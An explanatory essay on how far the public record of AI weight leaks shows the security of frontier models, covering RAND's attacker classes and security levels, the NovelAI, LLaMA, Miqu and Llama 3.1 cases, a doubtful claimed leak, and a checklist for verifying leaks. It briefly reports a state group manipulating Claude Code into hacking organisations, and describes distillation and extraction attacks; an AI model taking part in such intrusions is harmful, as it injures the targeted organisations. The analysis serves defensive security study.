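# What the Public Record of Weight Leaks Can and Cannot Show About Frontier Model Security

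## Model weights, leaks and levels of protection

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A chatbot answers a question by running the words through billions of these numbers, which together hold nearly everything the model can do. Most companies that build frontier models (models that match or exceed the most capable of their time) keep the weights on their own guarded systems and sell access to the answers. Even so, the weights of a few models have appeared on the open internet without the developer's permission. There is no public evidence that a state has ever stolen a frontier model. Judging how secure frontier weights are from these two facts is difficult, and it requires some vocabulary.

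### What a thief gets

Stealing weights is attractive partly because it avoids the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). A thief would still need computing power to run the model, as well as its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. An engineer may be able to work out the architecture from the weights file.

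The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, wrote in 2024 that a developer that publishes weights can no longer withdraw access or see what people do with the model, and that users can remove the safeguards with a little further training. NTIA was writing about deliberate releases, but the same applies to stolen weights.

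A hosting site can delete its copy of the weights, but people who have already downloaded them can pass them on by other routes, including peer-to-peer networks that no single party controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that no method exists for rolling back every copy. NTIA suggests, however, that legal demands work better against very large models, because people tend to run those in commercial data centres. This helps little if the holder is a government with its own data centres.

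Copying a model's weights leaves the original files in place, so the developer will learn of the theft only from traces in its logs, from an informant, or from the copy surfacing somewhere.

A *weight leak* is the appearance of weights in public without the developer's permission, however they got out. A *weight theft* is the unauthorised copying of weights, whether or not anyone publishes them. An employee who copies the weights and posts them on a forum commits a theft and causes a leak. If a developer exposes its own weights through a badly configured server, there is a leak but perhaps no theft. An intelligence service that copies the weights and keeps quiet commits a theft without causing a leak. A theft is *covert* if the thief intends the developer or the public never to find out. Because leaks are public by definition, a list of them can be close to complete, but outsiders cannot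 tell how complete a list of thefts is.

### What else an attacker might take

News reports about "hacked AI companies" often concern something other than weights, most commonly source code or training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2024 RAND study, compares the theft of weights with the theft of training methods. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A spy who had obtained this technique before it was published would have gained a lasting advantage, but not a working model.

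Model weights and training techniques also leak in different ways. Frontier weights ran to terabytes by 2024, and RAND expected their size to make copying easier to detect or block. An engineer can carry a training technique out in memory or share it in a chat message. The newsletter piece *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that in 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. That system might well have contained training secrets, but the breach is not evidence that the hacker got close to accessing the weights.

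Account misuse is a separate problem. In *Nightmare Fuel*, iDrop News recounts an Anthropic report on a Chinese state-sponsored group that manipulated Claude Code, the company's programming tool, into trying to hack about 30 organisations, and succeeded in a small number of cases. The group needed access to the tool, but not a copy of the weights. Anthropic noticed the activity because it ran through the company's own service. If the group had run stolen weights on its own machines, Anthropic would have had no activity to detect.

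*Distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs, is the hardest case to classify. It copies some of the other model's abilities without taking the weights. RAND lists it as a way to steal weights because the result can come close to a functional equivalent. But it should be counted separately when judging how well a company guards its files, because the distiller uses the same interface as customers, and even perfect protection of the files would not prevent it. A related technique, model extraction, tries to calculate the weights themselves from a large number of answers. Researchers have used it to recover one component of several OpenAI models through ordinary paid access. Extracting a whole model would count as weight theft, but RAND's experts disagreed about whether anyone could do it, with answers ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

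### RAND's attackers and levels

People now grade the security of model weights on a scale from the 2024 RAND study. For the study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Some are mundane, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others involve bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, or picking up a machine's electromagnetic emissions from outside the room. The most violent are armed break-in and military takeover. Most of the 38 have precedents in real attacks on other kinds of targets.

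These attacks differ greatly in who can carry them out, so RAND sorted them into five classes of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5. The figures below are upper bounds for a single operation.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No tools in place, no access |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Own hacking tools, no access |
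| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; an insider has far fewer resources but real access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as intercepting communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the very best | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

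The classes describe operations, so one country can appear in more than one row. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful of targets they care about most. Inspecting a company can't show whether its weights are among those targets, because that depends on the state's priorities. RAND grouped criminal gangs and *insiders* (people with legitimate access to some of a developer's systems) together in OC3 because guarding against either costs about the same, although the measures differ.

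Each class has a matching *security level*:

- SL1 should stop hobbyists, and hackers who fire the same attack at everybody and hope.
- SL2 should stop most professionals in search of an easy target, including capable groups on a low-priority job. It does not allow for insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks at this level.
- SL3 should stop well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
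- SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5 should stop most of the operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

For the first four levels, RAND writes that a system "can likely thwart" the attacker. For SL5, it writes only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so, and it adds that nobody could build one in 2024. Work on SL5 has continued. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists what developers would have to start on now to have SL5 within reach by 2028 or 2029. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sketches purpose-built sites where special hardware lets data flow in only one direction.

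RAND also gave each level a benchmark, a list of measures that its experts considered the minimum for reaching the level's goal. The benchmarks include two independent layers of security for SL3, four for SL4 and eight for SL5. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that adopts RAND's goals and principles but expressly leaves the concrete measures aside. A level reported by a company or newspaper may therefore mean either that the listed measures were checked or that someone judged the goal met. For example, EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) says that security reviews put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three.

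A rating of SL3 is a prediction that an OC3 attacker would probably fail, whether or not one has ever tried. RAND's researchers relied on expert judgement rather than a count of attempts, partly because known attacks are only a subset of the real ones, and counting only detected operations would make advanced attackers look rarer and weaker than they are. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already keep everyone out, while others thought no system could ever be much of an obstacle to an OC5 operation. A rating of SL4 is therefore less likely than a rating of SL2 to mean the same thing to everyone who uses it.

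### Has it happened, and would it work?

Outsiders who ask whether frontier weights are safe usually want to know both whether a theft has happened and whether one would succeed if somebody tried.

Suppose a homeowner never locks the door, and in ten years nobody has tried the handle. There has been no burglary, but a burglar who tried the door would get in. Ten years without a burglary would be evidence of good security if burglars were known to have tried the door every week. Without some idea of how many tried, we can't tell whether a house wasn't burgled because it had a good lock or because no burglar was interested.

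A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two answers can drift. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and *n* attempts take place independently of one another. The chance of at least one theft is then

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

A badly defended company can easily have suffered fewer thefts than a well-defended one. If nobody tries to steal its weights (*n* = 0), a company suffers no theft even if each attempt would have a 90% chance of success (*s* = 90%). A company that stops nine attempts in ten (*s* = 10%) has about a 65% chance of losing its weights at least once in ten attempts. The 65% is only an illustration, because real attempts on the same target are not independent: attackers learn from failures and defenders patch holes.

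In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Microsoft researcher Herley (2016) gives the general version of this argument. A break-in shows that a system was insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because the break-in may simply not have come yet. Even a theft that never happens may have been possible. Herley's example is a weak password of six lowercase letters, which Herley had used at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident.

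Herley mainly criticizes claims that systems are insecure. If nothing can show that a system is secure, then nothing can refute a person who calls it insecure. Someone who says that AI companies are wide open to foreign spies can't be proved wrong, since every year without a reported theft also fits the claim. Herley's remedy is to attach a time limit, because a claim such as "a state will steal this model's weights by the end of next year" can turn out to be false.

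Even the dated version assumes, as Herley openly states, that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs. That is reasonable for an online bank account, where the customer sees that the money is gone, but it may fail for weights, because a covert theft is designed to go unnoticed. To reflect this, the house example should add that the burglar, if there was one, photographed the papers in the desk and put everything back. The owner then cannot be sure of the answer to the first question either.

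People tend to read the public record of leaks and thefts in one of three ways. Some are alarmed, and think the leaks show that AI developers guard weights poorly, so a competent state could steal them with little trouble. Others are reassured, and think the defences are holding because states have had strong reasons to try and no state theft is known. A third group thinks the record cannot show much either way, because the leaks resemble state espionage too little and a covert theft could too easily stay hidden.

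## Listing the known leaks and deciding what counts

The weights of at least four well-known models have appeared online without the developer's permission: an image generator from NovelAI in 2022, Meta's LLaMA in 2023, a Mistral model nicknamed Miqu in January 2024, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The total depends on how one defines a leak, a theft and a frontier model. Several widely reported "leaks" of 2026 did not involve weights.

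### The four cases

NovelAI, a small company that sells AI story-writing and image generation, announced in October 2022 that someone had broken into its account on the code-hosting service GitHub and into other repositories. Its source code and image models soon circulated as a torrent, which people download from one another rather than from a central server.

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 as a family of four language models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). It sent the files only to approved applicants, who included researchers, government officials and members of civil society, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. On Friday 3 March, somebody posted a torrent of the files on the anonymous message board 4chan. Vice called this the first leak of a proprietary model from a major tech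 firm. NovelAI's model had leaked five months earlier, but NovelAI is not a major tech firm.

The most detailed account of what happened next comes from the AI researcher Shawn Presser, known online as shawwn, who published the transcript of an interview with The Verge. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so Presser looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker. It still worked, and delivered the models straight from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes per second. After Presser publicised the link, Meta disabled it within two hours. Ninety minutes later Presser had put a full copy on Cloudflare, which charges nothing for outgoing traffic, and the models were available again.

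People are often too sure about who leaked LLaMA. In shawwn's opinion, the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee, and Meta could probably identify the person by matching the link against its records. Meta acknowledged in a statement, printed in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". This could describe a genuine researcher who ignored the terms or someone who got approval under false pretences.

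Leaking LLaMA took almost no skill, since anyone who can download a file can make a torrent of it. Getting good answers from the model was harder, and for several days the consensus on Twitter was that LLaMA was bad. The interview attributes this to Meta's default settings, which made word choice too random and didn't stop the model from repeating itself. shawwn judged the model, with those settings corrected, very close to the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3. CyberScoop reported that LLaMA matched or beat GPT-3 and two large Google models on benchmarks, and called it the most powerful language model available to the public. However, GPT-3 dated from 2020, and OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 eleven days after the leak.

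Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research practices regardless. Meta let anyone download later Llama models, which matters for the last of the four cases.

At the end of January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter language model called Miqu to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which the French company Mistral offered only as a paid service. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on Twitter that the model was Mistral's. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer and described the files as a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2. On the Hugging Face page, Mensch suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral, but he did not demand that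 they take the files down.

The last case, Llama 3.1 405B, is barely a leak, because Meta released the model to everybody the day after the leak was reported. On 22 July 2024, users reported that a torrent and a Hugging Face upload contained the model, a file set of roughly 800 gigabytes. The uploader's identity is not publicly known, and many people could have had early copies, since Meta had arranged for more than 25 partner companies to offer the Llama 3.1 models at launch. Of the four leaked models, this one came closest to the frontier, as it was competitive with OpenAI's GPT-4o in Meta's own tests.

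| | NovelAI | LLaMA | Miqu | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeared online | October 2022 | 3 March 2023 | Late January 2024 | 22 July 2024 (reported) |
| Model | Image generator | Language model, up to 65 billion parameters | Language model, 70 billion parameters, compressed | Language model, 405 billion parameters |
| Authorised holders | NovelAI | Meta and approved applicants | Mistral and early-access customers | Meta and probably launch partners |
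| How the weights got out | Break-in to code repositories | Someone with a download link from Meta shared the files | A customer's employee uploaded them | Unknown |
| Public release planned? | No | No, only case-by-case access | No | Yes, for the next day |
| Skill needed to get them out | Some hacking ability | Almost none | Almost none | Unknown |
| How the public learned | Company statement and torrent | Torrent on 4chan | Hugging Face upload | Torrent and Hugging Face upload |
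| Developer's response | Confirmed the break-in | Acknowledged attempts to get round the approval process | Confirmed the leak | Released the model |
| Against the best of its day | Strong at anime-style pictures, but narrow | About level with GPT-3, well behind GPT-4 | Behind GPT-4 | Close to GPT-4o |

A broad count gives four leaks. Excluding the model that leaked one day before its free release leaves three, and also excluding image generators leaves two. Only one of the four, NovelAI, began with an outsider known to have broken into the developer's systems. None combines a known break-in with a model near the frontier. An even broader count could include, for example, the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its early weights reached 4chan in August 2022, some days before the planned public release, when only researchers were supposed to have them.

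Small leaks are easy to miss, so the list is probably more complete for famous models than for obscure ones. Hugging Face alone held 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). A little-known company's private model could be posted there under an invented name and go unrecognised for a long time.

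### Leaks without weights

Counting headlines gives yet another answer. In spring 2026, the American company Anthropic appeared in at least four separate stories about leaks or theft, and a careless analyst could count each one as a weight leak.

On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that an accidental data leak had revealed the existence of an unreleased model. The leak exposed information about the model, not its weights. A few days later, Anthropic published an update to Claude Code from which outsiders could extract the source code. *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (OECD, 2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributes the exposure of 500,000 lines of code to a packaging error. This leak didn't expose weights either, because Claude Code doesn't contain them.

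The same database entry covers Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms had used networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities. This is distillation, or something close to it. Although the entry's title includes the words "Model Theft", nobody alleged that the firms had copied the weights. The entry's summary is labeled "AI generated", which is a reason to use such databases to find cases but not to classify them.

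The fourth story has the most misleading headline. In April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people who gained unauthorised use of the model through a vendor's computing environment, reportedly by guessing where it was located. This was a security failure, but it gave them no copy of the weights.

An incident counts as a weight leak if outsiders could still run the model on their own computers after the developer cut off all their access. By this test LLaMA was a weight leak and Mythos was not. Outsiders also keep the source code and extracted answers after losing access, but neither is enough to run the original model.

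### Whether anyone has stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with input from more than 100 experts, states that there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases of weight theft as of December 2025. This may surprise readers who remember the LLaMA leak. Whether it holds depends on what counts as theft, what counts as confirmation, and which models are in scope.

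If theft means any unauthorised copying of weights, the statement is wrong. Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had uploaded Miqu, and neither the employee nor the customer had permission to distribute it. Whoever posted LLaMA on 4chan also lacked permission. If an employee who posts weights is a thief, someone outside the company who posts weights received under restrictive terms seems to be one too.

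On a narrower and perhaps more natural reading, a thief takes something they had no right to hold in the first place. Miqu is then a breach of trust, because the customer had the weights legitimately. Bengio and colleagues seem to draw a similar distinction when they write "theft or leakage". LLaMA is probably also a breach of trust, but only if the leaker's application was honest. Someone who posed as a researcher to get the download link would have obtained the weights by deception, which most people would call theft. We can't classify Llama 3.1 405B without knowing who uploaded it.

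NovelAI is the hardest case for the statement. An intruder broke in, the company announced it, and the models were on the internet within days. The announcement mentioned proprietary software and source code but not the weights, so the company confirmed the break-in but not, strictly, the theft of the models. However, users gave the leaked model and NovelAI's paid service the same prompt and the same seed (the number that fixes the random choices in making a picture), and the two produced practically the same image. Two separately trained models would not do that, so the match seems about as good as a confirmation from the company.

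The statement still holds because Bengio and colleagues limit their report to general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and concentrate on the most capable of them. An anime-style image generator adapted from the freely available Stable Diffusion falls outside that limit. Anyone who quotes the sentence without the limit therefore claims more than the evidence supports. A safer version would be that, as of December 2025, nobody had publicly documented a case of an intruder breaking into a developer's systems and taking the weights of a general-purpose model.

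Even that version leaves out covert thefts, as well as any theft that a developer discovered and reported privately to a government.

### The Numbat upload

A list can also be too long, because anyone can upload files and call them a leak. Around 1 November 2026, a Hugging Face account named burner22 posted what would have been the most serious weight theft ever made public. In *numbat*, burner22 said the files were a checkpoint (a copy saved during training) of Anthropic's next Mythos-class model. The page described a model of about 14 trillion parameters in 772 files, or shards, totalling 7.72 terabytes. The uploader did not explain how they got the files and asked readers not to enquire.

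The uploader gave several reasons to believe the claim, including the name Numbat. It did appear to be a real codename, because the Claude Code source that leaked in March contained a programmer's comment about removing a section "when we launch numbat". But by November the comment had been public for seven months, so a hoaxer could have taken the name from it.

Another reason was that the architecture matched "what would be expected" of such a model. This is weak for the same reason, since people's expectations of an unreleased model come from published research and speculation, which a forger can also read. The page also mentioned a training log and test results, both of which are easy to make up.

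The uploader relied most on the internal consistency of the files, and the numbers are consistent. Hugging Face's automatic count showed 6.8 trillion parameters, less than half of the 14 trillion claimed, but the number format could explain the gap. The files used NVFP4, a compressed format from the chip maker Nvidia that stores each value in four bits. Two values fit into one byte, so a program that counts bytes as parameters would report 6.8 trillion for a model that had 13.6 trillion. Those values would fill 6.8 terabytes. NVFP4 also stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 values, which adds 0.85 terabytes and brings the total to 7.65, close to the advertised 7.72.

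Still, this only shows that the uploader understood the format. A program can fill 7.72 terabytes with random numbers in valid NVFP4, and each shard will pass the checks that burner22 described. One of the two verification commands on the page was even weaker evidence, because it only printed the total size from the index file, a text file that the uploader had supplied.

Other details were also suspicious. The page's list of files included only the first of the 772 shards, and the uploader told people who asked for more that the rest were on their way. For some time, visitors could apparently examine very little of the supposed model, although every shard was vouched for on the page. The uploader said that Anthropic's testing team compressed its checkpoints to NVFP4 to run them on Trainium2, an Amazon chip. But NVFP4 is a format for Nvidia's hardware, and Trainium2 has no built-in support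 for it. A team might conceivably use it anyway to save memory, but it would be a strange first choice. According to the page, the model also hadn't finished training and could be expected to produce raw, unpolished text, which provided an excuse for bad output.

None of this proves a hoax. A genuine thief might also refuse to name a source, upload slowly and describe the testing set-up wrongly. The trouble is that nearly everything on the page is about as likely to appear with a fake as with a real leak, and evidence of that kind should hardly move anyone. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

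odds of a real leak after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if real ÷ probability of the evidence if fake)

To use invented numbers, suppose that one in a hundred anonymous uploads advertised as secret frontier weights is real, and that all of the real ones and 80% of the fakes are internally consistent. Finding that an upload's files are consistent then raises the probability of a real leak only from 1% to about 1.25%. If 30% of real leaks but only one fake in a thousand contained a working link to the developer's own servers, as the LLaMA torrent did, finding such a link would raise the probability from 1% to about 75%.

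Numbat had nothing comparable to that link. The page showed 5,846 downloads by 1 November, but that count reflects curiosity and isn't evidence that the files were real. Based on the uploader's evidence, Numbat was more likely a hoax than a leak, so it belongs in a list of unverified claims, separate from the four cases in the table. That would change if Anthropic confirmed the leak or if someone independent successfully ran the complete model.

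### How to check a claimed leak

The five uploads suggest a routine for checking the next one, starting with the cheap and safe steps. These should rule out many fakes before anyone needs expensive hardware.

1. **Save the evidence without running it.** Copy the page, the file list, the dates and the files' checksums (short codes that change if a file changes), because uploads can disappear within hours. Then scan the files and open them only on an isolated machine. Faisal describes five uploads on Hugging Face that carried a Windows trojan, in one campaign as an 11-megabyte program behind the last block of weights, where the software that loads models never looks. People had downloaded the five 2,428 times before the site disabled them. Five bad uploads among more than three million is a tiny share, but a sensational leak makes excellent bait. One of the loading methods on the Numbat page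 required users to let the uploader's own code run on their machines.

2. **Establish what supposedly got out.** The claim may turn out to concern source code, an internal document or unauthorised use of a service, in which case there are no weights to check.

3. **See whether the files are all there and add up.** The size should match the number of parameters and the number format, as it did for Numbat. A mismatch is good evidence of a fake or an incomplete upload, while a match is worth very little.

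4. **Compare the files with public models.** The easiest way to fake a leak is to rename a model that anyone can download, perhaps after a little extra training. Comparing the weights themselves will usually expose this. Comparing only the architecture can mislead, as Miqu shows: it had the structure of Llama 2 because Mistral had started from Llama 2, and a hasty checker could have dismissed a real leak as a copy of Meta's model.

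5. **Test a single piece.** Trained weights have patterns that random numbers lack. The first shard of a language model often contains its embedding table, which assigns a list of numbers to each word or part of a word. In a trained model, words with related meanings have similar lists. If "Monday" is no closer to "Tuesday" than to "giraffe", the table is probably junk. Passing this test does not show whose model it is, since a forger could borrow the table from a public one.

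6. **Look for something that only the developer could have supplied.** The working link in the LLaMA torrent is the best example. A watermark like Miqu's can do the same job, though usually only the developer knows how to read it.

7. **Run the model and compare its behaviour.** If the developer sells access to the same model, put the same questions to both, with the same settings and seed where the service allows it. This worked for NovelAI and pointed to Mistral in the case of Miqu. Poor answers alone should not count as a refutation, because LLaMA gave poor answers until users fixed the settings. An unreleased model is harder, as there is nothing to compare it with. The best substitute is a set of new, difficult questions that no downloadable model can answer, since a forger can imitate a file format but can't easily imitate abilities that no public model has. For Numbat this would have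 been costly: by the uploader's estimate, it would take about 85 Trainium2 chips just to hold the weights.

8. **Read the developer's response closely.** Mensch's statement settled the question of Miqu. Meta's was vaguer, although its quick closure of the download link amounted to an admission that the link was genuine. A takedown from a hosting site is weaker evidence, because the site may be acting against malware or the misuse of a company's name. Silence is weaker still, as a developer has reasons not to comment on either a hoax or a theft.

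9. **Record a status and a date.** "Confirmed", "probable", "unverified" and "refuted" are enough. By this standard Miqu is confirmed, and so is LLaMA, given the link. NovelAI is confirmed as a break-in by the company and as a weight leak by the matching pictures. Llama 3.1 405B is probable, and anyone who kept the early files could settle the matter by comparing them with the ones that Meta released the next day.

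## Judging which models and attackers the leaks speak for

A leak proves that one person could leak one copy of the weights on one date. Applying that finding to other models, developers or attackers requires further facts about them.

The Miqu leak proves something narrow. An employee of a Mistral customer leaked the customer's copy, so we know that Mistral could not rely on that customer's staff in January 2024. We don't learn how well Mistral's own servers would have resisted a hacker, because nobody had to get past them. The LLaMA files did come from Meta's servers, but those servers were meant to deliver the files to anyone with a valid link, so that leak didn't test Meta's defences against intruders either. The NovelAI leak did begin with a break-in, but only at a small company in 2022. We don't know who leaked Llama 3.1 405B, so that leak proves the least of the four.

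### From amateurs to states

A tempting way to get more out of the leaks is to say that if amateurs managed it, states certainly could. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, argued this way in April 2026, after members of a private Discord chat gained unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos model. If a random Discord group had got in, Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez, "it's already been breached by China". Applied to weights, the argument goes like this:

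1. An amateur obtained the weights from one developer's system.
2. A state can do anything an amateur can do.
3. So a state could have obtained the weights from the same system at the same time.
4. Other developers protect their weights no better.
5. So a state could obtain the weights of any frontier model.

RAND defines each class of attacker as having all the capacities of the classes below it, so on its scale a state can do anything an amateur can. The people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu, however, needed almost no skill but had access that most intelligence officers lacked. A state would have had to get that access first, perhaps by applying to Meta in a researcher's name or by recruiting someone at a Mistral customer. Intelligence services do such things routinely, and Meta's application form would have been only a minor obstacle. It seems safe to conclude that a state could have obtained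 LLaMA in early March 2023. We can't be as certain about Miqu, because the state would have needed to find a willing employee.

The LLaMA leak shows that a more skilled attacker could also have obtained LLaMA's weights, but not that such an attacker could obtain another company's. To conclude that, we would need to know that the other company's controls are no better than Meta's were in 2023, and we can't learn that from the leak.

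Some of the controls differ a great deal. At two bytes per parameter, the four LLaMA models come to about 236 gigabytes, which takes 18 minutes to download at the 220 megabytes per second that shawwn reported. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* describes network limits that slow transfers out of sensitive environments, so that copying several terabytes takes longer and is easier to notice. The company doesn't publish the limits, but if one were 10 megabytes per second, a five-terabyte model would take nearly six days to copy. Anthropic also requires a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights, and rejects operations on sensitive resources from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials. That last measure should block downloads through a forwarded link like the one in the LLaMA torrent.

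RAND's own estimates are similarly limited. Its experts scored how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with only basic security, equivalent to SL1. A high score for a state therefore can't be assumed to apply to attacks on a developer with much stronger defences.

The conclusion about states could still be true. Anthropic says that its protections are not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, which is a far better reason to believe that a state could steal Claude's weights than the LLaMA leak is.

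Lindner's version also replaces "could" with "has", and using a model with breaching a company. The Discord group had help from a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. A state could plausibly have found the same way in, but the group's success doesn't show whether China tried. No one has reported that the route led to the weights. Anthropic said at the time that it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems, according to Tech Brew (2026). The company's August risk report covers what seems to be the same incident and says that nobody accessed the weights, according to a security blogger's reading of it, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

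### How the leaked models differ from the most valuable ones

That August report also disclosed Anthropic's Model 2, a useful contrast with the leaked models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that it is more capable than Mythos 5, then the company's strongest announced model, and that staff use it to write software and generate training data. Anthropic has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

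**Outside recipients.** Meta sent LLaMA to every applicant it approved. Mistral gave the model behind Miqu to "a few selected customers", in Mensch's words as quoted by the technology news site VentureBeat. Anthropic has not announced sharing Model 2's weights with anyone outside the company.

The number of people who hold a copy of a model matters because any one of them can leak it. The formula for repeated break-in attempts applies here too. If each holder has a 1% chance of leaking the model, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 99% with 500 holders and 5% with five. The 1% is invented, and real holders differ, but the calculation shows why a leak from a widely shared model is weak evidence about a model that few people can copy. It also shows why an analyst should count people rather than companies. If five customers each let ten employees handle the files,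 the chance rises from 5% to 39%.

Users don't count as holders unless they can copy the weights. That excludes the thousands of people at more than 40 organisations who Lindner thought probably had access to Mythos.

**Planned release.** RAND points out that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it has no value. Meta was going to release Llama 3.1 405B publicly the next day, so it had little reason to invest heavily in keeping it secret for one more night. LLaMA was a less extreme case. Meta wanted to restrict it to non-commercial research, but it also wanted many researchers to have it, and CyberScoop reported that Meta presented the project as "further democratizing access" to AI research. Mensch said that Mistral had distributed the model behind Miqu "quite openly". The watermark suggests that Mistral cared about leaks, but a watermark only helps to trace a copy that somebody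 finds. It doesn't prevent copying, and it is of little use against a thief who keeps the copy private.

Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, so a leak would give competitors something they could not otherwise buy. That gives Anthropic a reason to spend more on secrecy, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic has done so.

**Distance from the frontier.** RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing news reports about LLaMA and Miqu. The count is defensible on a generous reading of "among the most capable." LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks but was well behind GPT-4, which came out within two weeks of the leak. Miqu was closer to the top than Mensch's phrase "an old model" suggests. The Decoder reported that it beat every language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark, but it was still not the best model available in January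 2024.

How far ahead Model 2 was in August depends on the measure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi relays that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a broader index of abilities, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi estimates is about a month of progress. Anthropic has since released a newer model, described in its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so the lead over Mythos 5 may no longer mean much. But in August, Model 2 was at or very near the frontier. Of the leaked models, only Llama 3.1 405B had been that close, and Meta was about to release it anyway.

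Whoever posted LLaMA on 4chan wanted other people to have it, and so, it seems, did the employee who uploaded Miqu. Neither had to defeat any serious security. An intelligence service trying to steal Model 2 would probably face more obstacles, bring more skill, and want to go unnoticed. The leaks show what happens when someone with access chooses to share the weights, but they are a poor guide to how a patient, well-funded team would fare against people trying to stop it.

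These four differences don't all make Model 2 safer. Having few holders and no planned release should protect it from the sort of person who leaked LLaMA. But a frontier model also attracts stronger attackers, and their incentive to steal it may be growing. According to rud.is, Anthropic argued in its August report that stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation make other ways of obtaining a model's abilities more expensive, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. Model 2 may well be much safer than LLaMA was from a bored researcher but no safer from a state.

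The public record also has a selection effect, because leaks tend to come from the worst-guarded copies. Someone who estimates the security of all models from the ones that leaked will therefore underestimate it, at least against amateurs.

### Lessons that carry over

Some of the failures behind the leaks had nothing to do with the quality of the model, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the leaks as stories about cheap models that nobody was trying very hard to protect. These failures leave a good case for alarm even without the argument that if amateurs could get the weights, states could too.

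Sharing model weights on trust does not keep them restricted for long. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that the LLaMA files were on 4chan soon after applications opened, despite Meta's checks and licence. A licence can give the developer grounds to complain or sue, but it cannot stop someone who has the files from copying them. The same would be true of Model 2.

Miqu also shows that a single partner or insider who can copy the weights is enough for a leak, however reliable everyone else is. RAND makes a similar point about additional copies, since a thief can take a less secure one and ignore the best-guarded system. Its experts disagreed about what to do, though both sides could accept these points. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless authorised access is cut to the low tens of people, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

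Leaked copies can't be recalled either. Vice reported that Meta was sending takedown requests and that a GitHub page with the model had gone offline, but the torrents stayed in circulation.

Customers can't download a "closed" model, but its weights may still be held outside the developer's own building. In February 2026, Anthropic served Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. It also supplied versions for national security work on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. These arrangements differ from sending a customer the files, and people dispute how close the cloud companies' staff could get to the weights. Still, a closed model's security depends partly on other companies, as Miqu's did.

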